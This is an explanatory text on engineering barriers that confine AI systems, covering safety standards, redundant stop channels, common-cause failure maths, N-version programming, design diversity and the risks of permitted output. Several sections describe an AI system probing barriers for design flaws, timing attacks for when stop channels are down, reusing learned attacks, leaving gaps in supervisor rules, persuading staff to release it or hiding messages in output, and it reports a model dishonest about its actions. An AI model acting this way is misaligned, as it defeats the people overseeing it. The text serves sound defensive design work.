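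ISO published a revised version of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 version. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the changes also include two classes of robot, new cybersecurity rules and clearer requirements for functional safety. The cybersecurity rules apply only where an attack could affect the robot's safety. Machine Design says that every robot manufacturer has work to do before its products meet the new version.

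Guidance written specifically for AI is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it provides information but does not set requirements. It covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, AI used to design a safety function, and a non-AI safety function that protects people from equipment an AI system controls. Only the third keeps learned components out of the safety function. TR 5469 also notes that some existing safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

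TS 22440, the successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469, is meant to set requirements for functional safety in AI systems. Its first part covers conventional safety functions around AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026. For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is already available.

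Aviation has a standard for the override itself, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks an untrusted function while the aircraft operates and a trusted function can take over. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance. The standard presents this approach as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe work on a second revision.

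A separate project by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), aims to give developers guidelines for assuring the learned component. The joint committee began work in 2019 and by August 2025 had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, but it was still developing the guidelines. Runtime assurance lets an aircraft maker limit what a learned component can do without waiting for agreement on how to certify it, but the maker still has to find a trusted function that can recover the aircraft. Finding one is fairly easy for a small drone that can land almost anywhere, and much harder for an airliner a few seconds from touchdown.

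## Redundant barriers and the failures they share

A safety controller, firewall or stop relay can fail. Engineers often add a second one so that a single failure does not remove the protection. In a system that confines an AI, this redundancy takes two forms.

Several barriers can block the same route. In the data-centre example, an agent that wants to send out a stolen file might have to escape from its virtual machine, break into the supervisor and then get past a firewall on a separate gateway. If each barrier has a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent (one does not make another more likely), the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

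Barriers on different routes don't back each other up. If a firewall guards the network and a search at the door checks for disks that staff carry out, data can leave through whichever one fails. If each barrier independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a leak is nearly 2%.

A controller can also have several stop channels. Each is a complete path from the sensor or button that starts a stop to the switch that carries it out. The designers have to decide how many channels must act before the AI system stops.

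### One-out-of-two and two-out-of-three

In one-out-of-two voting, either of two stop channels can stop the AI system by itself. In two-out-of-three voting, at least two of three channels must call for the stop. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real emergencies and, at any check when nothing is wrong, has a 1% chance of calling for a stop anyway. If the channels fail independently, the results are roughly:

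| Arrangement | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% (both must fail) | 2% (either can misfire) |
| Two-out-of-two | 2% (either can fail) | 0.01% (both must misfire) |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% (two must fail) | 0.03% (two must misfire) |

One-out-of-two voting makes missed stops a hundred times rarer but doubles false stops. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both, because one faulty channel can neither block a stop nor cause one. It needs a third channel and a circuit to count the votes, and because that circuit can fail too, it has to be simpler and more reliable than the channels.

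Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes on safety systems, gives the general rule that if k of n channels must act, the system fails to stop when n − k + 1 of them have failed. A false stop occurs when k channels misfire.

The right choice depends on how much disruption a false stop causes. One-out-of-two suits a dangerous test that staff can easily restart, while a service that other companies rely on may justify a third channel. *Guillotine* requires fewer votes to tighten isolation than to loosen it, for similar reasons.

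### How often a stop channel fails

A stop channel is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test or emergency. Engineers measure this risk with the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the channel does not work at a randomly chosen moment. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures that would prevent a stop, and T the time between tests.

Just after a test, the channel works. The chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is very close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises in a straight line from zero to λT, and the average over the interval is half the final value:

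one channel = (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> λt dt = λT/2.

With two independent channels in a one-out-of-two arrangement, both must have failed. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², and its average is

one-out-of-two = (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3.

Squaring the single-channel average would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because each channel is most likely to be down late in the interval, so their downtime tends to overlap. Lundteigen and Rausand also derive the divisor of 3 from downtime in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. The chance that both channels fail during the interval is about (λT)². When they do, the second failure comes on average two-thirds of the way through, leaving the system unprotected for the last third.

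Two-out-of-three voting fails when any two channels have failed. Three channels form three pairs, and each pair contributes (λT)²/3:

two-out-of-three = 3 × (λT)²/3 = (λT)².

A channel with a failure rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour has about one hidden failure in 114 years. If it is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its average failure probability is 0.0044, equivalent to 38 hours a year without protection. With two independent channels, the probability falls to 0.000026, or about 13 minutes a year. In theory, the second channel makes the stop about 170 times less likely to fail.

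### The beta factor

Most of that improvement disappears if some failures hit both channels at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from a common cause and disable all the channels together. It splits the failure rate into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The first part behaves like independent failures. The second disables the pair just as it would disable a single channel, so it has the single-channel formula:

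one-out-of-two = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If β is 0.1, independent failures contribute 0.000021 and shared ones 0.00044, for a total of about 0.00046. The second channel therefore makes the stop about ten times more reliable, not 170 times. Shared failures cause about 95% of the remaining risk, so the gain is roughly 1/β. The gain would be about 18 times if β were 0.05 and about 5 times if β were 0.2.

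This error can change how engineers classify a system. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, each ten times more demanding than the last (The 61508 Association, *SIL Calculations*, 2024). The figure calculated for independent channels falls in the range for level 4, but the figure that includes shared causes of failure reaches only level 3.

Adding a third identical channel, so that any one of the three can stop the AI system, lowers the total only from 0.00046 to 0.00044, because a shared failure still disables all of them. Vatn describes a less pessimistic method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which assumes that some shared failures leave the third channel working and so halves the contribution of shared failures to the total.

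For two-out-of-three voting, the same method doubles the shared part, because losing any two of the three channels prevents a stop. KIVI's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025) also doubles it, while IEC 61508 multiplies β by 1.5. In the example, two-out-of-three voting is therefore about five to nine times more reliable than one channel, depending on the method.

Multiple layers of protection can be less reliable than they appear if a single cause can defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion. But if a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause common to all ten, that cause alone would defeat them 1% of the time.

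### Estimating the shared part

Engineers rarely have enough failures from one installation to measure β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It suggested values between 11% and 20% for different kinds of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook, so earlier calculations may have been too optimistic. The number of shared failures varied widely between sites, and some sites had none for certain equipment, so an average may fit a particular installation badly.

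Where data are missing, engineers can score a design against a checklist. One method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear control systems, adds up scores for eight factors. The worst possible design gets a β of 0.3 and the best gets 0.001. Because this range is so wide, the result depends heavily on who does the scoring.

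These figures come from valves, sensors and nuclear control equipment. Nobody has comparable records for the barriers around AI systems, so the 0.1 in the example is an assumption. There is little reason to think the true value is lower.

### Testing more often

The table shows the effect of more frequent tests, using the same failure rate as before:

| Time between tests | One channel | Two independent channels | Two channels, β = 0.1 |
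|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0044 | 0.000026 | 0.00046 |
| Three months | 0.0011 | 0.0000016 | 0.00011 |
| One month | 0.00037 | 0.00000018 | 0.000037 |

Testing a channel monthly instead of yearly makes it 12 times more reliable. Two independent channels would become 144 times more reliable, but if they share causes of failure, the improvement is only about 12 times. A single channel tested monthly is slightly more reliable than two tested yearly. Testing needs no new hardware, but it may interrupt the AI system, and a technician can forget to reconnect the circuit afterwards.

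Staff can also test the two channels at different times. According to Vatn, testing one channel halfway between the other's tests reduces the independent part of the risk by 38%, but that part is already small here. Staggered tests help more if staff check both channels whenever one fails its test. They would then find a shared failure within six months instead of a year, which would roughly halve the total risk.

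All of these figures hold only if tests find every hidden fault. In a worked example from the 61508 Association, a shutdown system has three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. With perfect tests, the system fails about once in 717 emergencies. If the tests find only 90% of hidden faults in the sensors, 98% in the electronics and 85% in the valves, it fails about once in 295. The valve test checks that the valve moves but not that it seals. A test of a server's stop circuit could have a similar gap if staff heard the relay click but never checked that the server lost power.

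If the tests in the example are perfect, the valves account for about three-quarters of the risk and the electronics for less than 0.2%. If a data centre's stop circuit is similar, testing the switch that cuts the power would reduce the risk far more than duplicating the processor that sends the stop command.

### What barriers in an AI installation share

Hauge and colleagues distinguish a root cause, which makes a component fail, from a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. In one of their cases, emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. The valves were separate but all drew power from one hydraulic unit, and air had probably remained in its lines after an overhaul.

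An AI installation has its own coupling factors:

| Shared part | How one event can defeat several barriers |
|---|---|
| Power | A failed supply shuts down the supervisor and an energise-to-stop circuit while the agent's server runs on another supply. |
| Firmware | One faulty update gives every server the wrong memory-protection settings. |
| Administrators | Someone with rights to both the firewall and the hypervisor misconfigures both, or loses a password that opens both. |
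| Management network (the one staff use to configure and restart machines) | An intruder changes the settings of barriers that have no other connection in common. |
| Chip model | A flaw in the processor's design undoes memory protection on every machine that uses it. |

Separating the barriers removes some shared causes of failure fairly cheaply. For example, a stop circuit can have its own power supply and a different administrator from the firewall. A flaw in the chip model is harder to guard against, because a second processor of the same model has the same flaw.

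The AI model can be a shared part too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write, defend and test a piece of software, they may all overlook the same flaws. It cites research that compared many pairs of models and found that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A company that used the same model to write its supervisor's code and to check that code for mistakes would have less protection than two independent steps would provide.

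### When the AI system looks for the flaw

The probability calculations in IEC 61508 cover only random hardware failures, as Vatn notes. The formulas above therefore don't cover an AI system that searches for a way through the barriers. Design flaws have no failure rate, and routine tests may never trigger them, so testing more often does not help. Identical channels also share every design flaw, which in effect makes β equal to 1.

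The formulas average over the whole interval on the assumption that emergencies come at random. That assumption also fails, because an AI system that can tell when a stop channel is out of service can wait for that moment.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, though some security specialists disagree. The defender doesn't know which attack will come, when, or whether it will work. A probability can express that uncertainty even if nobody can measure it precisely, and designers can use it to compare two arrangements of barriers.

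They also show why barriers can share failures even when they have no parts in common. Let Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub> be the average chances that barriers A and B fail against an attack. Then

P(both fail) = Q<sub>A</sub>Q<sub>B</sub> + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the attacks that tend to defeat A also tend to defeat B. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to stop and never succeed, while each barrier fails against 20% of the difficult ones. Each barrier then fails 10% of the time overall, and multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail. The true figure is 2%, because both fail against 4% of the difficult attacks. If an AI system learns to use only difficult attacks, the figure rises to 4%.

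### Counting effort and attempts

Designers can measure a system's resistance to an attacker who is searching for a way in by the work a breach takes, rather than by how long a component lasts. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) applies this measure to a motor controller with three encrypted links, where an attacker had to forge messages on two of them.

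The same calculation applies to three heartbeat lines with separate keys if the AI system stops when two go silent. To keep running, it must forge the signal on two of them. If it can try a fraction e of the possible keys, it has a chance e of finding one key and about e²/2 of finding two. An AI system that can try 20% of the keys therefore has a 20% chance of finding one key but only a 2% chance of finding two. If it can try all of them, using separate keys only doubles its work. Redundancy therefore adds a lot of protection when the keys are already strong, but it can't make weak keys secure.

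Extra channels also give an attacker more targets. In a one-out-of-two system, taking over one channel is enough to cause false stops, which could wear down the staff's patience. If three supervisors each hold the real access keys, an agent can steal the keys by breaking into just one supervisor, even if it would need to control two to get a forbidden request approved.

An AI system can also keep what it learns from each attempt. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how much this matters. Let p be the chance that one attempt gets past a barrier, and n the number of barriers. If every attempt starts afresh and has to pass all the barriers at once, an attacker needs about L/p<sup>n</sup> attempts for a small chance L of success. If the attacker can reuse each method that works, it needs on average only about

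n(1 − p)/p attempts.

Suppose three independent barriers each stop 99% of attempts. An attacker who must pass all three in a single attempt needs 10,000 attempts for a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can defeat the barriers one at a time gets through all three after about 300 attempts. A fourth barrier makes the first attacker's task a hundred times longer but adds only about 100 attempts to the second's.

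Detection restores much of the benefit. Suppose controllers notice 1% of attempts, and each time they end the attack and repair the barriers. At each barrier, a breakthrough and a detection are about equally likely to come first, so the AI system gets past three barriers in about one attack in eight. Each additional barrier halves its chances. If controllers notice 5% of attempts, it gets past all three in about one attack in 200.

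Lohn's formula gives much lower chances of a breach because it uses the average number of attempts, which leaves out attackers who break through early by luck. In one of his examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 barriers, with a 5% chance of breaking through and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%. Including the lucky attackers raises that chance above 85%, and bringing it back under 5% would take a little over 20 barriers in total. His broader conclusion still holds, since a modest number of extra barriers can offset a very large number of attackers.

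The calculation also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, but OpenAI's agents did share what they learned in July 2026. Stopping one agent does not remove what it has already told the others. Detection helps only if staff then stop the attack, which OpenAI's on-call team did not do in June.

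## Building barriers in different ways

Two identical barriers share every design flaw, so an AI system that gets past one can use the same method on the other. Diversity means building barriers with different designs, parts or makers so that they share fewer flaws. It takes several forms, and each can leave something in common:

| What differs | A pair of barriers | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
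| Design | A gateway that checks destinations against a list, and one that accepts only messages in a fixed format | The operating system beneath both |
| Component | A stop circuit with a mechanical relay, and one with a transistor switch | The button that triggers them |
| Maker | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on one link | A chip that both suppliers buy from the same factory |
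| Team | Two supervisors that separate companies write from the same requirements | A mistake in the requirements |
| Physical principle | A data diode and a firewall | A technician who bypasses both |

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes two ways to seek diversity. Managers can let separate teams choose their own methods and hope they make different mistakes, or require each team to use a different method, such as a different programming language.

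### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few of them could make a very reliable system. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

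Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

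The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when independent failures would have produced less than one. Eight versions failed at once in two cases.

Some pairs were much worse than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed in all of those cases. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone. Version 24, also from Irvine, never failed together with any of the Virginia versions. Littlewood (1996) concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that even a reliable estimate of the average benefit would leave great uncertainty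 about a particular system.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several errors that also appeared in other versions.

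### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to these findings. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said the students had worked casually and tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than in any UCLA experiment with published rates. They conceded that one comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA researchers may have chosen difficult test cases.

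The critics also cited a later UCLA study, in which six versions written under stricter rules had very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that this study had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults could not show whether versions failed independently, because in their own experiment versions had often failed together through faults that looked unrelated.

Another objection was that the anti-missile program was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification ran to 6 pages, compared with 64 in the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ. The UCLA versions also had to compare intermediate results as they ran, so they all had to calculate the same ones.

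The reply is convincing on the main point. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 versions of another program and also found that failures were not independent. The size of the effect in industry is much less certain, because all of these experiments used small programs written by students. Nobody had run a controlled comparison of how often versions fail together under different development methods.

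Diversity still helped. According to the reply, groups of three versions with a majority vote had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 18 times lower than a single version's. If the versions had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been more than 600 times lower than a single version's.

One of the criticisms matters more for a supervisor than it did for the missile program. A majority vote gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, the voter finds no majority and can report a fault. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which gives no answer when one is needed has failed. For a supervisor, though, the lack of a majority can be safe, because the supervisor can refuse the request. Swedish railways used this principle with two signalling programs, turning the lights red when the programs disagreed.

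A supervisor built in two versions can refuse any request unless both versions approve it. This protects against a mistake in one version, but not against both being wrong. Each version answers only yes or no, so if both misjudge a forbidden request, they will always give the same answer and the request will be allowed.

### Why the same inputs defeat several versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even when programmers write them independently. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so many programmers get them wrong.

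Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. One randomly chosen version fails on that input with probability θ. A second version, chosen separately, also fails with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance can't be negative, so on average two versions do no better than independence, and they match it only if every input is equally difficult.

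Suppose half the inputs have θ = 0 and the other half have θ = 0.02. The average is 0.01, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. But no version fails on the easy half, and on the hard half both fail with probability 0.02² = 0.0004. The average over all inputs is 0.0002, twice the figure for independent failures. The formula gives the same result, since θ is always 0.01 away from its average, which makes the variance 0.0001.

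The more the difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs, the less a second version helps. In each row below, a single version fails 1% of the time:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Both versions fail | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 for all | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| θ = 0.02 for half, 0 for the rest | 0.0002 | 50 times |
| θ = 0.1 for a tenth, 0 for the rest | 0.001 | 10 times |
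| θ = 1 for a hundredth, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | None |

Small differences in how difficult inputs are can have large effects in very reliable systems. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, and a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. Majority voting among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes 17 versions.

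Adding more versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of possible versions fail on a certain input, the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group. Requiring every version to approve a request avoids this problem, though it blocks more legitimate requests.

These averages assume that inputs arrive as they would in ordinary use, but an AI system can search for the hard ones. Even at the joint failure rate of 0.0002, an agent guessing blindly at ten thousand requests a second would get one past both versions in about half a second on average. A second version of a weak check therefore does little to stop a search unless something else limits the number of attempts.

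### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same pool of possible programs, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider versions that programmers develop by deliberately different methods. If θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are an input's difficulty under methods A and B, the chance that both fail has the same form as for attacks on two barriers:

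P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>]E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

Here the covariance, Cov, can be negative, because inputs that are hard under one method may be easy under the other. When it is negative, the two barriers are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A fails with probability 0.018 on half the inputs and 0.002 on the other half, with the probabilities reversed for method B. Each method fails 1% of the time overall. The probability that both fail is 0.018 × 0.002 = 0.000036 on every input, about a third of the 0.0001 that independent failures would give.

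Even with forced diversity, the covariance is positive if the same inputs are difficult for both methods, and the pair then fails together more often than it would if the failures were independent. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the Eckhardt-Lee result is the worst case in this situation.

Littlewood shows that the same reasoning applies to hardware, with harsh conditions in place of hard inputs. If an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type and one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on that type, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. A different type of pump might tolerate those conditions and be vulnerable to different ones.

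In practice, it is hard to know in advance which inputs or conditions will defeat a design. Nobody can list them all for a supervisor, or therefore confirm that two supervisors have opposite weaknesses. Designers can still look for pairs with no obvious weakness in common. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute methods for some systems that need only one working version, but they found no simple rule for two-out-of-three voting.

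### How nuclear regulators handle shared failures

A reactor's protection system often has several identical digital channels, and one software flaw could stop them all from shutting the reactor down. NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a way to check for this. Engineers divide the system into blocks, assume that identical blocks fail together, and work out whether the plant could still cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If it could not, they need something different enough to keep working through the shared failure.

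The report lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Functional diversity could mean stopping the nuclear reaction with control rods in one system and with injected boron in another. Signal diversity means detecting the same danger through different measurements, such as temperature and pressure.

NUREG/CR-7007, which the NRC published in 2010, combines these into three broad strategies. The first uses different technologies, such as analogue and digital circuits. The second uses different approaches within one technology, such as a microprocessor and a chip with configurable logic. The third uses different architectures within one approach, such as two families of microprocessor. Each strategy adds other differences, such as different people or signals, to make up for what the systems still share.

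Branch Technical Position 7-19 tells NRC staff how to review a company's analysis. It is guidance, so a company can propose another way to meet the regulations. Under Revision 9, from 2024, a company can address a possible shared failure by building enough diversity into the system, testing a simple device thoroughly, providing a different backup, or showing that the consequences would be acceptable. It can also use a risk assessment to argue for measures other than diversity. The NRC still normally expects operators to have manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable.

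Testing one system can't easily replace using several different ones when the reliability target is strict. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The main protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor originally had this target. The regulator accepted one failure in 1,000 demands after an analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

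The nuclear method would also suit an AI installation. An operator could assume that every copy of the supervisor fails at once, then ask what still keeps the agent off the internet and whether anyone can stop it. If the only way to stop the agent is a command that passes through the supervisor, the installation needs a different stop channel. The operator could repeat this for each shared processor, operating system and password. Unlike the formulas for random faults, this method does not require a failure rate, but someone still has to think of every shared part.

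### A diode beside a firewall

A data diode and a firewall work well together because they fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI system needs to receive data but should send nothing out. A software flaw or a mistaken rule might let data out through the firewall, but a diode on the same link would still block it unless someone had connected the missing outbound fibre, which the AI system cannot do by sending a message.

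The firewall can also restrict who sends data in, which the diode does not do. If the firewall wrongly admits a harmful message, the diode will not stop it. The two back each other up only against outgoing data, and only if that data has to pass both. If the firewall has its own route to the internet, an agent can bypass the diode.

People are the main reason a firewall and a data diode might fail together. A technician who needs a two-way connection for an urgent repair may both change the firewall rule and run a cable around the diode. Putting different staff in charge of the firewall and the cabling would make this less likely.

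### Chips from two makers

The data-centre company could run the agent on a processor from one maker and the supervisor on a separate machine with a processor from another. An agent that used a processor flaw to escape its virtual machine could not then use the same flaw against the supervisor.

Different manufacturers can still make the same engineering choices. The *DDRop* attack on protected memory affected chips from both Intel and AMD, though it did less damage on AMD's. The two machines may also have the same network card or run the same version of Linux, and a flaw in either would affect both machines even if their processors were different.

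Airbus used both different processors and different software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Boeing used different processors in the 777 but decided against separately written software, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements. The same concern applies to a supervisor, since two isolated teams may avoid copying each other's bugs but still both misunderstand what the agent should be allowed to do.

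### A supervisor that the agent's model did not write

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. But if one model writes ten versions of a supervisor, any request that is hard for that model to judge may defeat most of them.

The problem is more serious if the model also runs the agent. It may overlook the same dangerous action both when writing the supervisor's rules and when choosing what to do. It could also leave a gap in the rules on purpose, which the models of accidental failure do not cover.

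In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) report a principle they call generator-guardian separation. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One, an architect of 5G telecoms equipment, said that one AI system should generate code and a different one should produce the guardrails around it. He compared this to having different people write and test a program: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should." Two other interviewees described a weaker form, in which a second model checks the first one's output.

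The study records what practitioners think and do, but it did not measure whether separation prevents failures, and only one interviewee proposed the full principle. The reasoning behind the principle is sound, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the benefit will be well below what fully independent barriers would give. Their programmers wrote programs that shared faults, even though some of them had never met and lived 3,000 miles apart. Two language models may have more in common than those programmers did, because developers often train them on much of the same text.

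Models may make some of the same mistakes only because certain questions are hard for all of them. Researchers disagree about how to allow for this when they measure whether models share mistakes more often than expected. For a supervisor, the cause matters less than the result, since a request that fools both models gets through either way.

The agent's model should write neither the supervisor's specification nor its code. If it writes the specification and another model turns that into a supervisor, the second model may reproduce the first one's mistakes. It is safer for people to write a short specification, for a different model or a person to write the supervisor, and for people to review the result. The supervisor can still be a small, fixed program, even if a model helped to write it.

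### The price of a second design

A second design needs its own updates, spare parts and trained staff. With chips from two makers, the operator has to follow two sets of security warnings and test every change to the supervisor on both. If staff fall behind on the less familiar design, that barrier may still have many known flaws when someone needs it.

Some costs grow more slowly than the number of versions. Developers must write every version in full, but Littlewood and colleagues note that developers can test versions against each other, which may make checking cheaper. This method can miss the faults that matter most, because versions that share a mistake can give the same wrong output. It is also unclear whether N-version programming is worth the money. Knight and Leveson pointed out that almost none of the university experiments had compared it with alternatives such as better testing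 or formal verification.

Diversity can also make a system easier to attack. Suppose a company keeps copies of a model's weights on servers from two chip makers, and each maker's processors have a 5% chance of a serious new flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the effect depends on what an attacker has to do:

| Arrangement | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|
| All servers from one maker | 5% |
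| Servers from two makers, with the full weights on each | 9.75% |
| Servers from two makers, with both needed to recover the weights | 0.25% |

In the second arrangement, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of the two products, so buying from two makers nearly doubles the risk of theft. It may still be worthwhile because the company can switch off the vulnerable servers and keep its service running on the rest. In the third, one server might hold the weights in encrypted form while the other holds the key, so a flaw in one product reveals nothing useful. That protects the stored weights, but the machine that runs the model has to decrypt them, so an attacker would target that machine instead.

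## What passes through a working barrier

A barrier that works perfectly still lets through whatever its designers meant to allow. In the data-centre example, the agent writes bug fixes and the company installs them. If a fix contains a hidden flaw, the supervisor will probably pass it on, because bug fixes are permitted output. The flaw then runs on the company's other machines, outside all the barriers around the agent.

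### Why permitted output can do harm

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered building AI systems inside a simulated world and studying them there before deciding whether to let them out. He argued that a "leakproof" version, from which no information escapes, would be pointless, because people have to at least observe a system to get any use from it, and what they observe can change what they do.

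An AI system can cause harm through its output without breaching the barrier. That output is useful only if a person or program acts on it, and that person or program usually has access the system lacks. A barrier can limit a message's length and route, but it can't make the message safe to act on.

The output may be false. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. An operator who relied on a model's false account of its actions could approve a dangerous next step.

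Some output is too complicated for anyone to judge. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems that do biological research and propose long amino acid sequences for laboratory machines to make. A scientist could read a whole sequence without knowing what the protein would do.

An AI system's output can also persuade someone to release it. In the AI box experiment, devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one person plays a confined AI system and tries to talk another into letting it out. Babcock and colleagues cite the experiment and a replication as reasons to think people are a weak point. Both were informal and covered only deliberate release. An AI system might also get someone to release it by accident, since plugging in a cable can look harmless to a person who doesn't know what it connects.

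One proposal is to build an AI system that only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls such a system an Oracle AI and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

### What the remedies cost

Controllers can restrict the form of the answers, delay them, show them to fewer people, or have someone check them independently. Each restriction makes the AI system less useful:

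| Restriction | What the controllers give up | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | Explanations, designs and programs | A false answer to an important question |
| A delay before release | Fast service and tasks with many steps | Anything that nobody examines during the delay |
| Fewer readers | A public service | Manipulation of the remaining readers |
| Independent checking | The checkers' time | Flaws that the checkers can't recognise |

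The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed several narrow formats in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). Babcock and colleagues describe one in which the AI system answers a few yes-or-no questions and the controllers shuffle the answers before anyone sees them. In a fixed order, 20 answers could encode any of about a million messages. If a reader sees only how many were "yes", there are 21 possibilities. But that reader can't tell which answer belongs to which question, so someone has to match them up again before using them, and that person could receive the longer message.

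Even one bit can do serious harm. If an engineer asks whether a chemical reactor is safe to start, a false "yes" is enough.

Delays add up when an agent works in steps. One *Airlock* test task made about 15 web connections and took a minute and a half. Holding each connection for ten minutes so that a person could look at it would stretch the task to about two and a half hours.

If fewer people read the AI system's output, controllers can screen and train all of them. Babcock and colleagues note that the system could still try to trick these few people in extremely clever ways. The AI system might also reach others indirectly, for example by hiding a message in an image that a reader passes on.

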